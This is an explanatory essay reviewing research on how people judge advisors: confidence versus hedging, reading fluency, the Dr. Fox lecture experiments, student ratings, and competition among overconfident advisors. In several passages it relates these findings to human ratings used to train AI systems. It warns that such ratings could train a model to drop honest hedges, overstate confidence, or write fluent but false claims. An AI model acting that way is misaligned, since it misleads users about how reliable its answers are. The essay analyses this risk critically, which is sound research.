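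Where the doubt lies does not explain everything. "I am 57% confident" describes the advisor's own knowledge, yet it did as well as a prediction made with certainty. "There is some uncertainty around this figure" doesn't mention the advisor, yet it made people trust the information less. Van der Bles and colleagues used texts about facts that somebody could in principle find out, and numerical uncertainty did not reduce trust in the source there either. Stating how much doubt there is seems to help independently of where the doubt lies. Kerr and colleagues link this to ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known risks to unknown ones. A listener who hears only that a figure is uncertain has to guess whether it might be wrong by 1% or by half.

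Numbers can't be the whole explanation either, because advisors weren't penalized for saying "more likely", which contains no number. Personal hesitation doesn't always hurt advisors. In an interview that DailyGood republished, the persuasion researcher Zak Tormala recalled expecting certainty to help people who lacked credibility, then finding that it backfired under some conditions. His interviewer summed up the finding as uncertain experts being more persuasive. Perhaps listeners already believe an expert knows the subject because of the expert's credentials, so they don't mistake a moment's doubt for ignorance.

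### What is left of the confidence heuristic

These results conflict with the confidence heuristic less than they seem to, because researchers have called advisors "confident" for speaking firmly, for naming an exact figure and for giving a probability close to 100%. An advisor can do any one of these without the others. The two groups of studies mostly agree that people rate advisors higher when they speak firmly, since Gaertig and Simmons also found that saying "I am not sure" lowered ratings.

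Gaertig and Simmons's findings are also mostly compatible with Price and Stone's. Price and Stone had students compare bold probabilities with moderate ones, while Gaertig and Simmons compared a probability with a flat prediction. Listeners can prefer "57%" to "will win" and still prefer "90%" to "57%".

Gaertig and Simmons's 2018 results support their conclusion that advisors have no realistic incentive to be overconfident, but only for advisors choosing between an honest probability and a claim of certainty. An advisor can also inflate the probability, and the experiments did not test an honest 57% against an exaggerated 90%. Price and Stone's results suggest that listeners would often prefer the exaggerated forecast, at least when they don't learn how the forecasts turned out.

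Studies also disagree about whether people prefer precise estimates. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that participants did not rate ranges lower, but they cite work by Radzevick and Moore in which people were more likely to choose advisors who gave more precise estimates. Rude and colleagues propose that the difference depends on whether listeners think the answer is knowable. That fits their own studies, but they did not repeat the earlier experiments to test whether it also explains those results.

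### One forecast written four ways

Suppose an advisor believes there is a 70% chance of rain at an outdoor wedding on Saturday. The table compares four ways of saying so with the flat statement "It will rain on Saturday". The predictions assume that results from sports forecasts also apply to the weather, which people also know to be uncertain.

| Wording | What the listener learns about the doubt | Likely rating compared with "It will rain on Saturday" |
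|---|---|---|
| "There is a 70% chance of rain on Saturday." | How much there is, and that it comes from the weather | Higher |
| "I'm 70% confident that it will rain on Saturday." | How much there is, and that it is the advisor's | About the same |
| "It will probably rain on Saturday." | That there is some | Lower |
| "I'm not sure, but I think it will rain on Saturday." | That the advisor has some | Lower, probably by a wide margin |

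The first two versions give the listener the whole forecast. Someone who hears either of the others can't tell 55% from 85%, and that difference could decide whether they pay for a marquee. The wordings that listeners dislike here are also less useful, so a rater who marks them down is not just rewarding bluster.

The flat statement that it will rain does worse on accuracy. If the true chance is 70%, an advisor who treats rain as certain has an average Brier score of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for one who says 70% (lower is better). An advisor who says "There is a 90% chance of rain" scores 0.25, but may get the highest rating of the three if listeners prefer bolder probabilities. A rater who has learned to prefer probabilities to flat claims could therefore still reward overconfidence.

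The advice may not carry over to questions of fact. "There is a 70% chance that the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott" sounds odd because the city either is the capital or isn't, and the only uncertainty is in the advisor's knowledge. People seem to expect certainty about such things. Fox and Ülkümen describe a 1987 study in which participants claimed complete certainty about general-knowledge answers more than 15 times as often as about the results of upcoming basketball games. Rude and colleagues' results suggest that listeners who think an answer is knowable will prefer the advisor who gives it exactly. If raters penalize hedges in AI answers, they could therefore be reacting to the kind of question as well as to the wording.

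Medical advice may be another hard case. Gaertig and Simmons note that patients may tolerate less uncertainty than sports fans, and may prefer experts who add a clear recommendation to their forecast. An advisor can add a recommendation without hiding any doubt, for example by saying there is a 70% chance of rain and the couple should book the marquee.

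## Why easy reading passes for truth

A couple planning an outdoor wedding could read the same 70% forecast in one clear sentence or in a paragraph they have to read twice. Many experiments suggest that people think better of claims, and of the people who make them, when the wording takes less effort. Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy something feels to perceive or understand. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* separates perceptual fluency, the ease of recognising what is in front of you, from conceptual fluency, the ease of working out what it means. For example, clear type makes words easier to recognise, and familiar ideas are easier to understand.

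Suppose a reader finds a paragraph about mortgages easy to read, perhaps because of large type, short words or an article she read last week. She notices the ease but not the cause, and she treats the ease as information about whatever she is judging. If she is asking whether the paragraph is true, it seems truer. If she is judging the writer, he seems more capable, and if she is wondering whether she understands mortgages, she feels that she does.

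### Clear type and rhyming proverbs

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether legibility alone can make a claim seem true. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in colours that were easy to read (red and blue) and others in colours that were harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often.

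The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies, Dechêne and colleagues found that repeating a statement makes it seem truer by about 0.49 standard deviations.

Rhyme can also make a claim seem truer. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, gave 60 students 30 unfamiliar proverbs. Each student saw some in their original rhyming form, such as "Woes unite foes", and others with one rhyming word replaced, as in "Woes unite enemies". On a nine-point scale for how accurately the proverb described human behaviour, the rhyming versions averaged 6.38 and the two kinds of altered version averaged 5.15 and 5.33. Yet when asked afterwards whether proverbs that rhyme are more accurate than proverbs that don't, all 60 students said no. Asking raters whether style swayed them might likewise fail to reveal that it did.

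Whether ease explains the result is less clear. Students rated the rhyming and altered versions equally easy to understand, at about 7 out of 9. In 1999 McGlone and Tofighbakhsh thought that readers treated beauty as a sign of truth, as in Keats's line "beauty is truth, truth beauty". Their second paper, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 2000), attributes the effect to fluency instead. Rhyme might make a sentence easier to process without making its meaning clearer, but comprehension ratings can't show that.

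Reading times measure ease of reading more directly. PsyPost's *Expressions such as "all for one, one for all"* describes a study of 186 students who judged phrases whose second half reverses the first. The students rated these phrases as more accurate than paraphrases without the reversal and responded to them faster. The faster responses explained part of the difference in accuracy ratings.

### Why readers trust ease, and how reliably

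Readers have some reason to trust text that is easy to read. Mauritania's capital has one right name and hundreds of wrong ones, so a statement about it that reads easily because someone has heard it many times is more likely to be correct. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* gives the standard account that people learn over the years that ease goes with truth, and then use ease to judge what is true. Ease, like a firm tone, is good evidence only while it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones.

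If people learn to associate ease with truth, they should also be able to learn the opposite. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) reports experiments that changed the correlation between ease and truth in a learning phase. Afterwards, participants judged the easier statements less true. Training with colour contrast also reversed the effect of having seen a statement before, so the learning carried over from one source of ease to another.

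There is much more evidence that repetition makes claims seem true than that legibility does, and the evidence for legibility is more doubtful. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies of repetition with 31,184 participants. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies that tried to reproduce a 2008 finding that a statement seems especially true when it is easy to read after a run of hard ones. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make them easier to read. But participants did not judge them any truer, whether or not the change in contrast came as a surprise. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published studies, the effect of colour contrast looked less robust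 than researchers had thought.

Repetition and legibility both make a claim easier to read, but only repetition has a well-established effect on belief. Ease may therefore not be the whole explanation, and people may also believe a repeated claim because they feel they have heard it from somebody. Developers concerned about this bias in raters should worry less about typeface than about answers that sound like things the rater has heard before.

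### Long words and the writer's intelligence

Many writers assume that difficult prose impresses people. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) asked 110 Stanford undergraduates whether they had ever used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent, and 86.4% said they had.

His experiments suggest they were making a mistake. In the first, 71 students each read an extract from an application to study English literature at graduate school. Some read the original, and others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced either every noun, verb and adjective or every third one with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which gave a score from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance). The original extracts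 averaged 0.67, the partly altered ones −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1.

Swapping in words from a thesaurus may have made the altered extracts worse as well as harder to read, so Oppenheimer also did the reverse. He took a wordy extract from a sociology dissertation and replaced its long words with short synonyms. Readers rated the author of the simplified version more intelligent, at 4.80 out of 7 compared with 4.26 for the original. In another experiment, students thought better of the author of a passage by Descartes when they read the simpler of two published translations, whether or not they knew that Descartes had written it.

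Oppenheimer's evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. He describes his main results as significant at the usual 5% level, but the statistics he reports for the admission essays and the Descartes translations give p-values of about 9% and 6% on standard tests. All three vocabulary experiments do point in the same direction, though.

Armstrong (1980) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*. He suggested that readers who struggle with a paper from a respectable source may decide that it must be good, partly to justify the time they spent on it. He named the idea after the Dr. Fox lecture, in which an actor impressed a professional audience with a talk that made no sense. He asked 20 academics to judge the prestige of ten management journals and found that the harder journals to read had more prestige, with a correlation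 of 0.67. But after a correction for the small number of journals, difficulty explained only 13% of the variation in prestige. The more prestigious journals might also have covered harder subjects.

Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four papers to make them easier to read, and also wrote harder versions of two of them, without changing the content. He then asked 32 management professors to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

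| Subject of the paper | Easy version | Original | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and retail growth | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Payments in mail surveys | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Marketing professional services | 3.5 | 3.6 | none |
| When to leave a queue | 2.9 | 4.6 | none |

The easy versions got the lowest ratings, which fits Armstrong's conclusion that clear writing goes unappreciated. But the originals, rather than the hard versions, got the highest ratings in all four cases. The professors seem to have preferred the ordinary prose of a journal article to anything easier or harder.

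Read this way, both studies find that adding needless difficulty doesn't help an author, and they differ only on whether simplifying does. Oppenheimer's simplified dissertation was still fairly demanding (readers rated its difficulty 4.9 out of 7). Armstrong's easy passages were at about the level of a school textbook for 13- to 16-year-olds, much simpler than any of the journals. His readers were also experts, while Oppenheimer's were students. Oppenheimer suggested that experts may read jargon easily and take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider.

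Plain words should help an author with readers who don't know the field and blame the writer when they struggle. Hard words may help with readers who expect them or who blame the subject. A member of the public rating two AI explanations of a tax rule is closer to Oppenheimer's students. A tax lawyer might prefer the more technical explanation without necessarily judging its accuracy.

### When readers notice the cause

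The theory predicts that readers will stop using ease of reading as a cue once they can see that it comes from something irrelevant. Oppenheimer tested this by making pages hard to read in two ways. In one experiment, 51 students read an application essay in either Times New Roman or an awkward italic typeface. The instructions and rating scales were in the same typeface as the essay, so that students would not think the applicant had chosen it. Students rated the author's intelligence at 4.50 with Times New Roman and 4.04 with the italic typeface, a difference that is significant only on a one-sided test.

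In the other experiment, Oppenheimer printed half the questionnaires when the department's printer was low on toner. The pages were faint and streaky, so the reason they were hard to read was obvious. Students who received them rated the author more intelligent (5.0 compared with 4.0) and leaned towards admitting the applicant (2.0 on the 14-point range), while the others leaned towards rejection (−1.8). Oppenheimer's explanation is that readers tried to allow for the bad printing and allowed too much. Only 27 students took part, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the result.

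When McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) cautioned some participants to separate a proverb's poetic qualities from its meaning, rhyme did less to make the proverbs seem accurate. Telling raters to ignore polish could likewise reduce their bias, though some might overcorrect and penalise good answers for being well written.

### Clear lectures and the feeling of learning

Legibility is a rather artificial source of ease. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* argues that researchers should study more realistic ones, such as how clearly a teacher explains things. In 2013, Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney compared videos of a fluent and a halting speaker giving the same explanation. Students who saw the fluent speaker thought they had learned more, but a test showed that they hadn't. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues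 came to the same conclusion in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. However, Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) found in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* that a lecturer's fluency can affect both what students learn and what they think they learn.

People can feel that they have learned more when they have learned less. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in introductory physics courses at Harvard. The researchers randomly assigned students to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or to an active class with identical content and handouts, where students worked on the material themselves. Students in the active class learned more but felt that they had learned less. According to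 The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, almost 150 students took part, and those in the lecture agreed more strongly with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture". The researchers repeated the experiment the next semester and got the same result.

Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to the greater mental effort of active learning. Students seem to have taken that effort as a sign that they weren't learning, and the lecturer's smooth explanation as a sign that they were. The researchers also report correcting this misperception.

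Sometimes students correctly sense which format taught them more. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) had 146 second-year medical students attend one lecture and one interactive session, on different topics. After the interactive session, students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test, and their feeling of having learned was 0.56 standard deviations higher. These students had already worked in teams during their first year, so perhaps the effort no longer alarmed them.

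A clear explanation can make people reading advice feel qualified to judge it, even when they aren't. After reading a lucid paragraph on drug interactions, a rater may believe she now understands the subject well enough to see that the paragraph is right.

### Smooth and sure

Fluency and confidence are easy to confuse because they usually occur together, even in experiments. *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) compared two deliveries of the same 22-minute lecture by one instructor. The "fluent" delivery was strong, confident and deliberate, while the "disfluent" one was uncertain, hesitant and disengaged. *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (Carpenter, Northern and colleagues, 2019) defines a fluent lecture as smooth, confident and well polished. If students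 respond to such a lecture, nobody can tell whether the cause is its clarity or the speaker's confidence.

In writing, the two come apart easily. Consider two replies to someone who asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets:

- "Ibuprofen can make some blood pressure tablets work less well. I don't know whether yours is one of them, so check with a pharmacist before you take it."
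- "It is 100% certain that, as regards the ibuprofen, co-administration with tablets of an antihypertensive nature is that which one is able to undertake."

The first reply is easy to read and admits doubt, while the second is certain and nearly unreadable. The experiments on fluency suggest that raters would prefer the first, but the confidence heuristic suggests they would prefer the second. Finding out which cue matters more to raters would also require a smooth, certain reply and a clumsy, doubtful one.

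Raters who reward confidence push a model to change what it claims, by dropping the "I don't know", while raters who reward fluency push it to improve its sentences, which is harmless in itself and often useful. But hedges add words and give the reader more to keep in mind, so raters who prefer easy reading could also train a model to drop its hedges, even if they have no objection to doubt.

Fluency is also a poorer guide to truth when the writer is a language model. People who don't understand a subject often write about it badly, so muddled prose is a fair warning. A model can write a smooth paragraph about a drug interaction that doesn't exist, without the muddle that would warn its reader.

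## The Dr. Fox lecture and what satisfaction ratings measure

In 1970 three American researchers, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly, arranged a smooth, confident and empty lecture to find out how experienced professionals would rate it. Opponents of student ratings have often cited the resulting paper, *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973). Student ratings of teaching resemble the ratings that train AI advisors, because in both cases the rater may know much less about the subject than the lecturer or AI being rated. But universities can also set exams, so researchers can compare how much listeners liked a lecture with how much they learned from it.

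### An actor with a false biography

The lecturer was a professional actor, Michael Fox. The researchers introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. According to *Significance*, a statistics magazine, they also made him a pupil of the mathematician John von Neumann. His subject was "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". (Game theory studies decisions in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do.)

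Skeptic Ink, a blog site, traces the script to a 1962 *Scientific American* article by Anatol Rapoport and reports that Fox trained for only a day. Farnam Street's *Rating teachers is educational seduction* describes how the researchers coached him to use double talk, invented words, contradictions and conclusions that didn't follow, mixed with jokes and references to unrelated subjects. Armstrong reports that the talk lasted an hour, with half an hour for discussion.

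Fox had three audiences, 55 people in all. A forum post, *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, lists them as 11 people at a teacher training conference, 11 mental health educators, and 33 educators and administrators taking a graduate course in the philosophy of education. The first group saw him in person, and the researchers showed a film of that lecture to the other two, according to *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a Norwegian review of the research on Dr. Fox.

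Each listener answered eight yes-or-no questions. *Significance* reports that in one audience, apparently the first, everyone said Dr. Fox had stimulated their thinking, 90% said he had organised his material well, and 90% said he had presented it in an interesting way. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) reports that favourable answers outnumbered unfavourable ones in all three groups and that nobody recognised the lecture as nonsense. According to *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014), some listeners said they had read Dr. Fox's publications. The written comments were more mixed. One listener found the talk too intellectual. Another, who may have been lost, thought Fox had left out the last few phrases that would have tied his ideas together.

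The study had no comparison lecture. The same people might have said yes to most of these questions about any speaker, so the results can't show how much Fox's manner helped him. The researchers also didn't test the listeners or ask them how much they had learned. A year later, in a paper with Reed Williams, Ware acknowledged that it was therefore impossible to know whether the audience had suffered an illusion of learning, as the 1973 paper had claimed.

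The questions were easy to answer favourably, because Fox did seem interested in his subject and a talk can be interesting without making sense. A reader of the original paper, commenting on *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, picked out only two questions as relevant, one about whether Fox used enough examples and the other about how well he organised his material. The study shows that professionals could sit through a meaningless talk outside their field and rate it well, with none of the 55 objecting that it was meaningless. It doesn't show that ratings ignore content, since the content never varied.

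### Separating delivery from content

Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, varied content and delivery separately. They hired the same actor to record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. Two covered 26 teaching points, two covered 14 and two covered four. Fox filled the remaining time with descriptions of experiments without their results, unrelated stories, and announcements of what he was going to cover. At each level of content, he gave one lecture flatly and one with enthusiasm, humour and warmth, a style Ware and Williams called "seduction".

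Students in three classes at Southern Illinois University were randomly divided into six groups. Each group watched one video, with no introduction of the speaker, then filled in an 18-item questionnaire and took a 26-question multiple-choice test. The analysis covers 207 students, about 35 per group.

| Delivery and measure | 26 points covered | 14 points covered | 4 points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
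| Lively: satisfaction | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Flat: satisfaction | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Lively: test score | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat: test score | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

When Fox was lively, students were about equally satisfied however much he covered, with no statistically significant differences among the three groups. But their test scores fell from 12.5 to 9.5 as he covered less. When he was flat, students who heard all 26 points gave clearly higher ratings than students who heard 14, while the 14-point and four-point lectures got almost the same ratings.

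This is the result people usually remember, and it supports the popular story that a charming speaker fools the audience and the ratings are worthless. The test scores fit that story less well, because students who watched the lively performance scored higher than students who watched the flat one at every level of content. Averaged over the three levels, lively delivery raised test scores by about 2.4 questions (roughly 0.7 standard deviations) and satisfaction by about 17 points (roughly 1.3 standard deviations).

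So a student choosing between two lectures with the same content would have been right to prefer the lively one, because students who heard it scored higher on the test. The ratings were misleading only when the lectures also differed in content. In the most extreme comparison, students rated a lively lecture that covered four points slightly higher than a flat lecture that covered all 26, though the difference could have been due to chance. Both groups averaged 9.5 on the test.

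If the same holds for AI advice, a rater who prefers a well-written answer is partly rewarding something useful, because readers may take in more of it. But Fox's low-content lectures on memory left things out, whereas a bad answer from an AI system often includes false claims. Delivery that helps listeners remember true points would presumably help them remember false ones too, though the experiment didn't test that.

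### Why lively lectures raised test scores

Ware and Williams were not sure that their students had learned more from the lively lectures. The students may have just tried harder on the test afterwards. Students watching a video for an experiment have little reason to concentrate, and a good performer may motivate them.

Later studies reviewed by Strømsø give this explanation some support. Williams and Ware (1976) paid students for correct answers, telling half of them about the money before the lecture and half after they had watched and rated it. Lively delivery had no relation to test scores, although students still rated the lively lecturer highly whatever he covered. Marsh and Ware (1982) reanalysed the original data and found that delivery affected both ratings and test scores among students who had not been promised a reward. Among students who expected one, only the content mattered.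 This would mean that delivery sways listeners less when they have something at stake.

Another experiment complicates that conclusion. Perry, Abrami and Leventhal (1979) tried to get closer to ordinary study by replacing the actor with a professor lecturing on the students' own subject, giving the students reading material, and telling half of them that a good result on a second test a week later could earn extra course credit. Ratings followed delivery regardless of content in only one of the four groups, the students who expected extra credit and had not studied the reading material. The prospect of credit did not stop those students from rating the lecture on its delivery, though perhaps reading about the subject would have.

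Marsh and Ware also objected to adding up the questionnaire into one total. They used factor analysis, a method that finds which questions people tend to answer alike, and found that the total combined at least five separate opinions, including ones about the lecturer's enthusiasm, organisation and knowledge. A lively delivery raised the students' ratings of his enthusiasm, which is reasonable, while covering more content raised their ratings of his knowledge. On this analysis, the students had noticed the difference in content, but the total score obscured this.

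Meier and Feldhusen (1979) used the same videos with a more detailed questionnaire and got a less reassuring result. Lively delivery raised ratings on every dimension, including those unrelated to enthusiasm, while content affected only ratings of the lecturer's ability to explain. They told some students that the university would use the ratings in deciding on the lecturer's promotion, and others that he would use them to improve the lecture, but the stated purpose made no difference. Whether students answer separate questions independently therefore seems to depend on the questions and the students, though the two studies don't settle this.

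In a meta-analysis of 12 Dr. Fox studies, Abrami, Leventhal and Perry (1982) concluded that a lecturer's expressiveness had a substantial effect on ratings and a much smaller one on learning, and that the reverse was true of content. This summarizes the experiments better than the stronger claim that students can't tell good teaching from bad.

Abrami and colleagues warned against applying the Dr. Fox results directly to real teaching. Few lecturers are as lively or as dull as an actor under instruction, and the experiments left out things that matter in a classroom, such as exchanges between lecturer and students. The relative effects of charm and content on ratings also depend on how widely the researchers varied each. Ratings would mostly reflect charm if lecturers covered much the same material but differed widely in charm, and would mostly reflect content if they were equally charming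 but some were unprepared.

### Ratings and exams in real courses

Real courses show how ratings relate to learning when lecturers vary by ordinary amounts and the marks count. Comparing ratings with grades is not enough to establish this, because students choose their teachers and many teachers set and mark their own exams. A generous marker's students could get good grades and give good ratings without learning much.

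The economists Scott Carrell and James West avoided both problems in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010) by studying the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory courses, gives all sections of a course the same exams, and requires students to take more advanced courses that build on the first. Professors whose students did well in the initial course tended to get better ratings, so the ratings did carry some information about immediate results. But their students did worse in the later courses, which neither the ratings nor the first exam could have revealed. One possible reason is that some professors teach closely to the exam, which makes a course clear and its test manageable but leaves students with less to build on.

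*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) examined whether students of higher-rated teachers score higher in the same course, using multisection studies from many institutions. In these studies, several teachers take separate sections of one course, all the students sit the same exam, and researchers compare each section's average rating with its average exam score. Earlier reviews had found small to moderate positive correlations, which universities cited as a reason to trust ratings. Uttl and colleagues argued that these correlations came from small studies and from journals' preference for positive results. Large studies showed little or no correlation, and their own updated analysis found no significant one.

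Each section supplies only one data point, however many students it has. In a study of ten sections, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while in a study of 100 sections about 0.20 is enough. If journals mostly publish significant results, nearly all published small studies will show large correlations, even if the true correlation is close to zero.

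Defenders of ratings can answer that multisection studies are a hard test because all the sections follow the same syllabus. Teachers have less room to differ in what they cover than Fox did between his six videos, and ratings can't track differences that barely exist. An exam may also miss some of what a good teacher gives students, such as an interest in the subject. Marsh and Ware's objection applies here too, since an overall average may hide a more accurate judgment on one of the questions. These are reasons to keep asking students about their courses, but they don't justify treating a satisfaction score as a measure of learning. Carrell and West found some relationship between ratings and immediate achievement, while Uttl and colleagues found almost none, and neither result would let a university use ratings alone to identify the teachers whose students learn most in the long run.

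### Enjoying a lecture and learning from it

Before the Dr. Fox study, Carpenter and Haddan had described a speaker who talked in confident generalities about a topic he didn't know. The students applauded, and almost all of them rated him favourably. But in Ware and Williams's retelling, the students later confessed they couldn't recall anything informative he had said.

In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad tested whether the same was true of Dr. Fox's audience. Babad had cited the 1973 study without watching the film, and so had many others. When the physicist Mikhail Simkin wrote to 70 authors who had cited the study, only five of the 48 who replied had seen the footage. Kurtz reports that watching it changed Babad's opinion of the research and led to the replication.

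Peer and Babad showed the original film to several groups of university students and gave them the original questionnaire. The students rated Dr. Fox favourably, as the professionals had. The researchers then tried to eliminate the effect. They left out the introduction that presented him as a world authority and replaced the yes-or-no answers with six-point scales. In case students were simply agreeing with the questionnaire, they reversed the questions and warned some students about this habit. They also showed the film to graduate students who had studied game theory. The ratings stayed favourable every time, so the false credentials do not seem to have been necessary.

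Peer and Babad also asked whether the students had learned anything, a question the 1973 questionnaire lacked. Most said they had not. The researchers concluded that students had enjoyed the lecture without being "seduced" into believing they had learned from it. The students who knew some game theory said the content was meaningless but found Dr. Fox engaging and entertaining. Their expertise let them recognise the nonsense, but it did not lower their ratings on a form that mostly asked about the performance.

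Accounts differ on how many students said they had learned something from the hour of deliberate nonsense. Kurtz reports that "almost all" said they had not, but Strømsø, who went through the detailed results, found that about 30% said they had. If Strømsø's figure is right, "ruled out" in the paper's subtitle is too strong. A few of these students may have meant that they had picked up a phrase or a joke, since the film does contain words they hadn't heard before. Even so, if a developer had used the students' answers as a training signal, a large minority of the labels would have been wrong.

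Still, listeners gave very different answers when the question changed. When asked whether Dr. Fox was interesting, they reported fairly accurately that he was. The 1973 researchers drew a conclusion about learning from answers about stimulation and interest, but they never asked listeners whether they had learned anything.

Asking people whether they learned only partly solves the problem. Fox's lecture is an extreme case because there was nothing in it to learn. Telling a good lesson from a slightly better one is harder, and the physics students whom Deslauriers and colleagues studied felt that they had learned more from the lecture that taught them less. Listeners' reports of their own learning seem most trustworthy when the content is very bad or when they already know enough to judge it. They seem least trustworthy in between, where most advice from a competent AI system falls.

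A satisfaction score mostly measures how listeners found the experience. It reflects differences in content when the delivery doesn't obscure them, when the listeners know the subject, or when the question directs them to the content. A preference comparison between two AI answers is less informative than any of these questionnaires because the rater returns a single choice, and no factor analysis of that choice can show whether the winning answer seemed better informed or was just more enjoyable to read. Written instructions can tell raters which quality to judge, but a user who presses the thumbs-up button usually hasn't been asked a question, and may mean that the answer was right, clear, or only pleasant to read.

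## How people choose advisors, and when feedback corrects the choice

Students in the Dr. Fox experiments could rate only the lecturer they had, but people who want advice can often choose between several advisors, each with a reason to sound better than the others. Raters comparing two AI answers also have to choose. Experiments in which people buy advice suggest that competition makes overconfidence worse, because advisors who lose customers to a bolder rival become bolder themselves. Listeners can correct their choice if they find out who was right, but with much everyday advice they have little chance of finding out.

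### Selling a guess

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran three experiments in which advisors tried to sell their advice. In the first, advisors competed for customers, and in the second, each advisor had one customer. Advisors were overconfident in both, which helped them sell, but they exaggerated more when they had rivals.

Moore described what seems to be an early version of this work in 2009, and *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise* (Ariely, 2009) explains the set-up. Volunteers earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs, and before each guess they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Each advisor had divided 100% among weight ranges. One might put 70% on 170–179 pounds and 15% on each neighboring range, while a more confident advisor might put all 100% on 170–179. Buyers saw the percentages but not the ranges,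 so they knew how sure each advisor was but not which weights the advisor had picked.

Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reports that buyers tended to choose the bolder advisors, and that advisors responded by giving more and more precise answers that were no more accurate. This increase in precision disappeared when buyers had only one advisor and decided whether to buy. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

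Always choosing the most confident advisor leads to overconfident advice even when every advisor is honest. Suppose four advisors are each right 70% of the time but estimate their own accuracy at 55%, 65%, 75% and 85%. Their estimates average 70%, which matches their true accuracy, but a buyer who always picks the most confident advisor is told 85% and gets advice that is right 70% of the time. If the other three then raise their claims above 85% to win back customers, the advice the buyer hears becomes more overconfident but no more accurate.

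In Radzevick and Moore's third experiment, competition drove overconfidence even when some advisors were better than others. Customers who know that advisors differ in quality have more reason to look for signs of it, and a weak advisor can imitate confidence more easily than a good record.

### Why honest advisors get drawn in

Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe this process among politicians as a confidence "arms race". If voters favour the more confident candidate, each candidate tries to sound more confident than the rest. Once they all express complete confidence, voters learn nothing from it, just as confidence stops being a useful cue once uninformed advisors sound sure as often as informed ones.

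Listeners who expect exaggeration can discount it, but they will then underrate advisors who don't exaggerate. David de Meza of the London School of Economics says in a University of Bath article that people discount what others claim about themselves, so anyone who is not overconfident will be underestimated. If listeners take 15 points off every claim, they will treat an honest 70% as 55%, and an advisor who wants them to believe 70% has to say 85%.

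Confident people also attain status more readily, according to work by Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) cited in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013). Moore and Bazerman describe an experiment that suggests why people may reward confidence. Researchers gave people a maths test, then told some that they had done very well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their real scores. The two groups did about equally well on a second test. Observers knew that the researchers had assigned high or low confidence at random, but they still bet on the confident group, and lost money. They may have believed that feeling confident improves performance, rather than that it is a sign of ability. A warning that some advisors bluff would not correct that belief.

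### Exaggerating for an audience

If advisors exaggerate their confidence only because customers reward it, they should stop when customers begin to punish it. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, tested this with 216 people recruited online. For each of ten stocks in turn, they predicted whether the price would be above or below a reference price and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they were right. Some did this in private. Others acted as advisors, and a partner saw each probability before deciding whether to pay to see the prediction. Each sale earned the advisor a ticket in a $50 prize draw.

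The partner was really a computer program based on the choices of earlier participants. On the first stock, each extra percentage point of confidence raised the odds of a sale by 5%. After that, an advisor's confidence could only reduce sales. Confidence in a correct prediction had no effect on the next sale, while each point of confidence in a wrong one lowered the odds of the next sale by 5%.

Participants were 81% confident on average but right 53% of the time. Advisors were more overconfident than people predicting in private, and still were in the tenth round. People predicting in private became less overconfident after a mistake and advisors did not, but the difference between these reactions was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

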